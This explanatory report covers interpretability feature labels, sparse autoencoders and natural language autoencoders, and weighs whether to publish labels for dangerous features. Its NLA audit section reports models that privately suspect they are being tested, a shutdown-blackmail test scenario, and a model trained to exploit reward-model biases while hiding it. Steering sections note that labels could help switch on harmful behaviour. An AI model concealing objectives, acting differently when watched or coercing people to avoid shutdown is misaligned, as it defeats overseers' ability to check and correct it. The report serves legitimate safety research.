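# Publishing automated feature explanations for frontier models, and why some are withheld

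## How a feature gets a written label

An automated feature explanation is a short text in which one AI model describes what a small part of another AI model responds to. These explanations come from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers in a large language model, so researchers have to work out afterwards what its parts do.

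Researchers can now break a model's internal activity into millions of parts, called features, and have a second model write a label for each. Anthropic did this in 2024 for Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized model at the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports features for Margaret Thatcher, brain science and errors in computer code, and also for deception, software backdoors and the making of biological weapons. Anyone who holds labels for dangerous features like the last three has to decide whether to publish them. The decision matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because a label that leads an auditor to a dangerous behaviour may also help someone else switch that behaviour on. How much it matters depends on what a label is and how well it describes the feature.

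### Activations, neurons and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A neuron is one built-in unit of the model, and its activation is a single number. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when that number is far from its resting level near zero.

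Early attempts to find out what a neuron does involved collecting the inputs that activated it most strongly and looking for what they shared, but the results were often confusing. One neuron in an image model fired on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, an example that Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) retells for lay readers. Researchers called such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. In the blog's toy illustration, two neurons can represent five concepts. For example, "dog" is 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, while "apple" is 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second. If models work this way, the thing to label is a feature, which is a direction in the space of activations that combines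 neurons in fixed proportions, rather than a single neuron.

To find the directions, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of features:

x̂ = b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + f_F·d_F

Here x̂, the approximation of the model's activations at one token, equals a constant b (the bias) plus the sum of each feature's strength f at that token times its direction d. The directions, which together make up the dictionary, stay fixed after training, while the strengths change from token to token. The SAE computes each strength by taking a weighted sum of the activations, adding a constant and setting any negative result to zero.

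Training minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the squared difference between the real activity and the approximation, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of all the active features. Using a feature therefore helps only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features, and no single feature would correspond to much. The penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate how strong the active features are, which researchers call shrinkage.

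Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token. Many features, called dead features, almost never became active. Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the next and eleven in the largest, so the number of labels that "San Francisco" gets depends partly on the dictionary's size and only partly on Claude.

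The approximation is also incomplete. The three SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activity, so up to 35% could lie outside every feature, where no label would describe it. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activity with the reconstruction from the best SAEs of that time makes a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed with the point but said the conversion into computing power is hard to do reliably.

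### From examples to a tested label

After training, a feature is identified only by a number in a list. Automated interpretation gives it a written description, starting from its top-activating examples, the passages on which it is most active. Templeton and colleagues ran two public text collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, through the model and kept the top passages for each feature, plus random passages from weaker levels of activity. For feature 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary, nearly all the top passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge. One is about reaching it before sunset, another about the guard on it, and a third about a different bridge whose colour people compare with it. The collections include none of the conversations between a person and an assistant on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude, so they are a poor guide to features that matter mainly in conversation.

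A language model then reads the passages, along with how strongly the feature activates at each token, and writes a phrase that covers them. For this feature, which is one of the easiest to label, the phrase is "Golden Gate Bridge".

A feature from the smallest dictionary was harder to label. It fired almost continuously on a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python function, so "typos" or "Python bugs" would have been a reasonable label. The researchers found that it also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on typos in English prose. It fired again on code that divides by zero, with every word spelt correctly. They settled tentatively on "errors in code", since they suspected that many other features represent other kinds of error. A model that sees only a list of top passages cannot run these tests, and it can easily settle on the first phrase that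 fits.

Researchers test a label on text that wasn't used to write it. A model receives the label and some new passages and predicts, token by token, how strongly the feature will be active. The closer the predictions match the recorded strengths, the higher the label's score. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family as the one under study, write the labels and make the predictions for 100 randomly chosen features and 100 randomly chosen neurons. The features scored significantly higher on average, which was the main evidence in 2024 that SAEs were worth the effort.

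In a related test of the bridge feature, Claude 3 Opus rated, on a fixed scale, how well the proposed description matched the text at roughly 1,000 places where the feature was active. The ratings were high wherever the feature was strongly active. As activity weakened, the ratings fell and the passages shifted toward other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments in general. "Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore an accurate label for the feature's strong activity and a loose one for its weak activity.

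These ratings measure specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it much harder to measure sensitivity, or how reliably the feature activates when the concept is present, because this takes an unbiased supply of text about the concept and because a feature may represent something narrower than its examples suggest. As a basic check on the bridge feature, they gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, with the English name removed. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activity of all the features. In the LessWrong thread, the interpretability researcher Leo Gao asked for explanations that are both necessary and sufficient for a feature's activity. Few published labels come with evidence of sensitivity.

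### Steering, and access to the weights

Steering means setting one feature's strength to a chosen value, higher or lower than it would naturally be, while the model runs. The rest of the activity at that layer stays the same, and the later layers compute the model's output from the altered activity.

When Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded strength, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours, and *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) lists some of the results. Asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Raising the code feature on a correct program made the model report an error that did not exist, and lowering it on a faulty program made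 the model predict the output the program would have given without the fault.

Steering is therefore also a demanding test of the label, because the researchers wrote the label from passages where the feature was active, then found that it predicted what would happen when they turned the feature up in conversations where it had been inactive. Labels can also be useful to people who want to steer a model but don't know its features. They can turn up a feature without a label, but in a dictionary of millions, they need labels to find the one they want.

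Outsiders usually need a model's weights, the numbers set during training, to steer its features. With an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines, read its activations and steer it. They can also train their own SAE and write their own labels. With a closed-weight model, such as Claude 3 Sonnet, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders send in text and get text back. They can learn from a published label that a feature exists, but they can't access the feature unless the developer offers a way, as Anthropic did for one day with a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

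### How accurate the labels are

The first large attempt gave poor results. In 2023, a project at OpenAI used a language model to write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, says about 1.7% of them turned out to be interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic scored the neurons of a tiny one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

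Features from SAEs did better in the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, but enthusiasm for them also cooled. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God". On closer inspection, it could fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams that mapped the same model also produced different maps.

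Attention then returned to neurons. On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved to the American interpretability startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that the old neurons looked tangled because of weak tools, flawed network designs and too little thought about what their inputs had in common. His main example is the neuron for cats and cars. A cat's face and the front of a car both contain a pointed V shape, and according to the Hindustan Times the neuron also fires on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face. If he is right, the neuron always had a single meaning that nobody had managed to describe.

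In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He cautions that these figures depend on the threshold below which an auditor ignores weak activity, and on what the auditor counts as one job. He also went back to GPT-2 XL and now estimates, the Hindustan Times reports, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

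The 1.7%, 70% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The newsletter thezvi, which sorted through the reactions to the essay, warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like, and the GPT-2 XL recount shows why. That network has not changed since 2023, but the tools have improved and the question has changed from whether a written description predicts a neuron's activity to whether the neuron has a main meaning. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each change contributed.

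The technical companion to the essay came on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model of the mixture-of-experts type, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, the experts. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote the descriptions, an advance on a model that only reads top passages. Then came three tests of whether the words were any good:

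- A judge model read a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time "vs random text".
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's activity token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers knocked the neuron out, which damages the model's predictions, and put the predicted activity in its place. That recovered 73% of the damage, counted against the most that such a repair could restore.
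- A model wrote text designed to set the neuron off, and the text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the easiest to quote but deserves the least weight. A random passage usually has nothing to do with the neuron, so the judge mostly has to tell a passage on the right topic from an unrelated one. For the bridge feature, candidate labels might be "Golden Gate Bridge", "bridges", "San Francisco" and "famous sights". All four would do well against random text, since few random passages mention any of these things, so the test could hardly tell the exact label from the three less precise ones. A test that included passages about the Brooklyn Bridge and Alcatraz could.

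Labels are less reliable for search when the feature is rare. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge errs on 5% of passages, whether or not the neuron fires on them. In a million passages, the judge would correctly pick out 950 of the 1,000 on which the neuron fires, but would also wrongly pick out 49,950 others. Fewer than 2 in every 100 of its picks would be correct. These numbers are invented, but such an error rate would be a particular problem for features that represent rare and dangerous subjects.

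The 73% is better evidence, because a vague description will not reproduce how a neuron's activity rises and falls across a passage. But it covers only strong activity. Tigges and colleagues defend that choice with an experiment in which they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the experts on each pass. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Weak activity therefore hardly matters on average, but it could still matter for some rare behaviour, because a behaviour that appears once in a million passages barely changes the average. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

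Nanda's doubts concern the wider claim more than any one score. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He finds its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also told the Hindustan Times that it may be possible to make sense of some of what a neuron does and still very hard to guarantee that this is all it does. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A list of correct labels can therefore leave out what the labelled parts do in combination. Goodfire has a partial answer, since Tigges and colleagues trace which neurons drive a given neuron and which ones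 use its output, instead of judging it by its top passages alone. It is unknown whether that scales to every combination that matters in a frontier model. Cammarata says he saw similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but his essay gives no figures for them.

Outside checks have only begun. On 28 November 2026 a little-known group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for a single token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more. The group also found that the Qwen model Goodfire tested needs 12% of its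 active neurons, rather than the 7.8% Goodfire kept, when the count includes a block of neurons that Goodfire had left untouched. These results don't measure the quality of individual labels, but they mean that a full account of one token in a large model would need hundreds of thousands of labels. The group has promised a second study in which it will label neurons itself and test the 90% figure directly.

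## What developers have published and what they kept back

Besides labels, a developer with a finished feature dictionary can publish the numbers that define the features, the passages on which they fire, test scores, a website for browsing them, or a way to steer the model. It can also publish only the method for building the dictionary. How useful any of these is to an outsider depends mostly on whether that person also has the model's weights.

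### The parts of a release

Every feature in a sparse autoencoder has two lists of numbers. The encoder vector contains the weights of the sum that gives the feature's strength at a token, so it works as a detector. The decoder vector is the feature's direction, and steering uses it. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, the report on a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, write a common form of steering as

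h′ = h + α·d

h is the model's activity at one layer, d is the decoder vector, and α is the steering strength, positive or negative, that the user chooses. Both kinds of vector work only on activations, so they are almost useless to an outsider studying a closed-weight model. The other parts of a release are text and software, and several are still somewhat useful without the weights.

| Part of a release | With an open-weight model, the holder can | With a closed-weight model, the holder can |
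|---|---|---|
| Encoder vectors | measure how strongly each feature fires on any text | do nothing, for lack of activations to feed in |
| Decoder vectors | steer the model with any feature | steer nothing, but count the numbers in a vector and so learn the layer's width |
| Top-activating examples | see what a feature responds to without running the model, and write or correct its label | do the same, because the examples are plain text |
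| Labels | search for a concept, then steer the feature that turns up | learn that the model has a feature for the concept |
| Scores | decide which labels to trust, and repeat the tests | decide which labels to trust, on the developer's word |
| Feature browser | look up features without writing code | do the same |
| Hosted steering | steer without owning the hardware | steer, with no other way to do it |
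| Method and code | train and label a new dictionary for the same model | do so only for other models |

Publishing the examples comes closer to publishing the labels than the table suggests, because anyone with the examples and their recorded activation strengths can produce labels by running a language model. A developer who withholds only the labels does little more than make readers pay to produce them.

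People who have both the weights and the vectors can also find features without labels. Deng and colleagues describe a contrastive method in which the researcher collects texts that strongly show a behaviour and texts that don't, runs both sets through the encoder, and compares each feature's average strength in the two sets. The features with the largest difference are the candidates for steering.

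They worked backwards from a fault in a similar way. A Qwen3 model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, so they ranked features by how strongly each fired on the faulty answer. A Chinese-language feature, number 6159, stood out, and when they suppressed it the Chinese disappeared. A published label would have saved them some time, but it matters much more to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, such as an auditor surveying an unfamiliar model.

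### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons" and that some of their decisions about the publication reflect this. For example, they did not report the model's size, left the units off certain plots, and used a simplified tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) instead of the real one. They did not say which of these choices were for safety and which were for competition, and none of the three concerns feature labels.

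The developers were fairly open about the features themselves, including the ones for deception, backdoors and biological weapons. For each feature they discussed, readers could see passages from the 20 texts that activated it most, and could click on its number for a larger random sample. They also warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

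Anthropic did not release the encoder or decoder vectors and gave no separate reason for withholding them. A decoder vector has as many numbers as the layer has activations, so releasing even one would have revealed something about the model's size, which the company had chosen not to report. It is unknown whether this influenced the decision.

The number of features in a dictionary also overstates how many labels there are to publish. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving roughly 12 million of its 34 million features usable. A feature for a subject that comes up once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead, so a feature for something rare and dangerous could go unlabelled.

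OpenAI announced its own large dictionary in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), 16 days after Anthropic. The dictionary contains 16 million features from GPT-4, a 2023 model whose weights OpenAI does not release. OpenAI published a paper, the code, a visualizer for features of both GPT-4 and GPT-2 small, and a full suite of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an early model whose weights anyone can download. It did not release the GPT-4 autoencoder and gave no reason for withholding it.

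The visualizer shows documents on which each feature fires. One GPT-4 feature responds to phrases about things being flawed, especially people. Its documents include a parent admitting to terrible days, a programmer writing that every software system has warts, and a writer complaining about corruption in churches. Readers can judge whether "flawed things" is a fair description of these passages, but they cannot test whether the feature fires on a new sentence about a flawed bridge, because that requires the encoder and GPT-4's activations. They can easily run this kind of test on GPT-2 small.

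Independent tests would have been useful because the dictionary had weaknesses, which OpenAI acknowledged. It said that many features were still hard to interpret and that it had no good way to check interpretations. When it passed GPT-4's activity through the autoencoder, the model performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. OpenAI thought that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

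### DeepSeek R1, Gemma and Qwen

With open-weight models, developers have released much more, and they have usually explained why they published, rather than why they held anything back.

In April 2025 Goodfire released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It trained one on R1's activity over its own reasoning dataset, which it also published, and the other on R1's activity over a large public collection of mathematics problems. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so most independent researchers can download it but cannot run it. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* explains that Goodfire also uploaded databases of the top-activating examples for every feature for these researchers. They are in much the same position as people studying a closed model, but they can still use the examples. Goodfire had removed some features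 from an earlier release for one of Meta's Llama models, but it mentions no removals for R1.

Goodfire also published its findings on steering R1, which was harder to steer than ordinary models. Steering from the first token of the reasoning fails, and it starts to work only after the model has produced an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire guesses that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt.

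The strength of steering matters too. Goodfire amplified an "answer quickly" feature on a question about the meaning of life and a division feature on a multiplication problem, and each worked only at certain strengths. With some features, steering too strongly made R1 return to its normal behaviour, and steering harder still made it incoherent. A good label is therefore not enough to steer reliably with a decoder vector, and practical notes like these can be as useful for steering as more labels.

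Google DeepMind has published the most complete set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for its open-weight Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs for every layer and sublayer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and for selected layers of the largest. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. There are more than 2,000 SAEs including the versions trained to different levels of sparsity.

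Lieberum and colleagues published the suite because few groups outside large companies could afford to train one, and because several of the earlier large dictionaries described proprietary models, which made them hard for others to build on. Training the suite took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk, or roughly 20 million gigabytes. The researchers hoped the release would make more ambitious safety research possible, and listed fixing hallucinations and preventing deception by autonomous agents among the eventual uses.

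People who don't program can also use the features. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), an interactive introduction on the public feature-browsing site Neuronpedia, includes steering, and Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* advertises that people can explore the features "without writing code". The suite's CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone reuse the SAEs for any purpose as long as they give credit. The Gemma 2 models have a separate licence written by Google, so any other conditions apply to the models, not the SAEs.

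Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the release to the whole Gemma 3 family on 19 December 2025, again with the stated aim of speeding up safety research. In Google DeepMind's example, the model's answer to a question about its preferences begins with a disclaimer about not having feelings, but with a set of "pirate" features turned on, the answer is about plundering for treasure. According to the list in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), *Gemma Scope 2* has the same split in licensing, with CC-BY-4.0 for the tools and Google's Gemma Terms of Use for the models. Google trained both suites on proprietary text that it has not published, so outsiders can run the SAEs but cannot repeat the training exactly.

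Alibaba's Qwen team followed in 2026 with Qwen-Scope, which covers all layers of seven Qwen models in 14 groups of SAEs. The largest dictionaries have about 128,000 features per layer, far fewer than Anthropic's 34 million, but almost all the SAEs have a negligible number of dead features. For six of the seven models, the team used the base version, which has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Like Google, the team trained its SAEs on in-house text. Neuronpedia (2026) lets visitors search feature explanations for Qwen3.5-27B, but it doesn't run the model, so they can't type in a sentence and see which features respond.

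The team's main argument for publishing is that features are practical tools for building models. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues identified safety-relevant features that the existing training examples hardly activated, then used the features' descriptions to generate new examples. A model trained on 4,000 of these and 4,000 ordinary safety examples scored 77.75% on safety tests, compared with 72.00% when the 4,000 additions were synthetic safety examples written without guidance from the features. The experiment used the written descriptions, whereas most uses of a dictionary need only the vectors.

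Another experiment used steering to make the model worse on purpose. Language models occasionally get stuck repeating themselves, but so rarely that training seldom corrects it. The researchers found the features that become more active during these loops, amplified them to produce looping answers, and trained the model to avoid such answers. They had first tried and failed to steer toward better answers, and concluded that "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones". The remark was about repetition and may not apply to dangerous behaviour, but it came from a team that was arguing for wide use of its tools.

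Qwen-Scope is also the release with the most explicit conditions of use. Deng and colleagues concede that "current interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". They forbid using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities, except for scientific research, and they forbid producing harmful content, including pornographic, violent, discriminatory and incendiary material. Anyone who breaks the rules automatically loses permission to use the tools and bears the legal liability. The project's owner has the final say on how to interpret the rules.

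These rules do not physically stop anybody, and Alibaba cannot see what users do with downloaded files on their own machines. The phrase "interfere with model capabilities" could also describe almost any steering, including the company's own examples. Users can avoid the terms entirely by training a new SAE, without Qwen-Scope, on one of the several Qwen3 models released under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use.

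Outside researchers have already trained their own SAEs for Qwen3, though for ordinary scientific reasons. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a set for the instruction-tuned models, the versions people talk to. It uses a public text collection so that others can reproduce the work, and it covers two places inside each layer that Qwen-Scope leaves out. When a model's weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can produce what the developer left out of a release.

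Published vectors also let outsiders test a developer's work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well 44 released SAEs, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI's GPT-2 suite and an academic set for Llama, reconstruct a model's activity on the same text. It also tests six from Qwen-Scope. Qwen's team excluded unusually large activations during training but did not specify the threshold, which makes the training conditions harder to reproduce. This looks like a documentation gap, and nobody has claimed that omitting the threshold protects anything.

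### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that does not use a fixed dictionary of features. A feature's label is written once and applies wherever the feature fires, but an NLA writes a few short paragraphs describing each new activation, which is the whole list of numbers at one token.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two further copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a text about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to recover the original activation. It keeps just the model's early layers, up to the one under study. Training minimizes the average of

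‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's text and R is the reconstructor. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction suffers, so the verbalizer learns to mention what matters. The researchers express the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right.

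Training from scratch failed because the verbalizer had never received an activation as input and produced nonsense. The researchers then first trained both copies on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for texts that led to good reconstructions, raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

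The procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have invented a private code. The researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

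The verbalizer sometimes invents details. Its description of a passage about Korean history wrongly stated that the text mentioned a particular historical source. Its claims were right more often about the general theme than about specifics, and were more likely to be true when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and look for confirmation elsewhere, but they could measure errors only in claims about the text, not in claims about what the model is thinking, which matter more and are harder to check.

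An NLA can also be used to steer a model, because its reconstructor turns text into activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the NLA's description at the end of the first line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, with matching changes to "carrots" and "habit". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

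#### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions showed it had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This inference appeared even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". These results led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in its original language.

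In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer and relied on it instead of the tool's result. A separate method, which traces how SAE features influence one another, supported this explanation.

The most important finding in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concerned evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the test shows little about how it will behave in use. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted the response as aware if the description of any token mentioned a test. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never said it suspected a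 test. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It was below 1% on ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training.

The method can miss awareness even though one token in 50 is enough to count a response as aware. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the descriptions revealed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the rates as a way to compare tests. The rates moved as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model toward or away from the idea of being tested, which is good evidence that the descriptions track something real.

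#### The auditing benchmark

For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training text included invented documents about an academic paper listing 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The biases ranged from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model, and succeeded if it worked out that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models.

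Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They tended to turn up a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea connecting it to the other habits.

The rise from under 3% to at least 12% is large, but even the best agents missed the answer about six times in seven. The researchers also had help that a real auditor might lack. Earlier work had found which layer contained a feature for reward-model bias, and they trained the NLA at that layer. NLAs from a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the underlying idea. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found. They raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, and those agents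 mostly searched data from the later stages of training. They did not help agents that could search only the early training text, because a simple search of that text found the invented documents almost immediately.

#### What Anthropic released

Anthropic published the training code, trained NLAs for several open-weight models, and a page on Neuronpedia where anyone can try them. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Outsiders can also train their own NLAs, though the reinforcement learning stage for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a serious expense for a university group but within reach of a company. NLAs are also slow to use, since they generate up to about 500 tokens for every activation they describe.

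Anthropic announced no release of the NLAs for Claude and gave no reason. Outsiders can read the excerpts in the paper, but they can't see what the verbalizer writes about Claude's activity in a conversation they choose. Releasing the verbalizer would be very different from publishing an SAE dictionary, because an SAE is a separate, much simpler network, while the verbalizer starts as a full copy of the model it describes. Publishing Claude's verbalizer would mean publishing the weights of a retrained version of Claude. That would be a problem for any company that keeps its models closed, even if it thought the descriptions were harmless.

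The released package for the open models includes the reconstructor. Someone who downloads the Gemma version can edit a sentence and turn it into a steering direction, as Anthropic did in the rabbit and mouse example.

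## Judging what harm a published label could add

A label is only a few words of text, so several things have to happen before it does harm. Someone has to find a feature worth using, combine its direction with the model's weights, and steer the model into doing something harmful. The label also has to help them get a result they couldn't have got without it. Developers can examine each of these steps before a release, and some are much more plausible than others.

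### Finding the feature

Labels are useful first of all for searching. Templeton and colleagues had too many features to inspect one by one, so they usually gave Claude a short prompt about a concept and looked at which features fired most strongly. At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the Golden Gate Bridge feature came first, followed by features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. A researcher can usually tell these five features apart by glancing at their labels instead of reading passages for each one. The team found that labels made all its search methods "much more effective".

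But each of those methods works without labels, only more slowly. One was to compare contrasting sets of prompts, much as Qwen's team did. Another was to look up the neighbours of features the researchers already knew, since features with similar directions tend to have related meanings. These methods require access to the model or its dictionary and some skill in choosing prompts, whereas anyone can search a published list of labels for a word.

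A search for something dangerous may also find nothing. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, and the largest had about 12 million. The model can still represent such a concept by combining broader features, as it could represent New York City with "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", but then no single label identifies it.

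This probably makes some kinds of misuse easier than others. Deceit, fraud and hatred are common subjects in ordinary writing, so a large dictionary is likely to have features for them. The technical details of making a weapon are much rarer and may have no features. The passages published for Claude's biological-weapons feature fit this pattern, because they discuss such weapons in general terms, as a news article would. Someone could use that label to find the topic, but would still depend on what the model knows about it.

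### Steering the model

People who have a model's weights can try to steer it without a dictionary. They can run a few prompts about a concept and a few unrelated ones through the model, then subtract the activity on the unrelated prompts from the activity on the others. The difference is a direction they can use for steering. Templeton and colleagues tried this for several concepts, using the same prompts that had led them to the features. They could not interpret any of the directions from the passages that activated them. In most cases, steering with these directions did not change Claude's behaviour as expected, even where steering with the feature had worked.

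They warn that this comparison covers only users with a few examples, and larger sets of prompts might do better. For those users, though, the published vectors seem to add a real ability, while the labels mostly save time. (Neurons come with the weights, so they may offer another way to steer without a dictionary.)

How much steering changes a model depends on the steering strength. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear, harmless example using Goodfire's SAE for Meta's open-weight model. The researchers asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

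At a steering strength of 0.4, the answer contained a few touches of pirate speech, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, apart from the size of the galaxy. At 1 many were wrong, and the model gave quantities in nautical units such as knots, with far more everyday magnitudes. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong. The researchers do not know how steering damages the model's recall.

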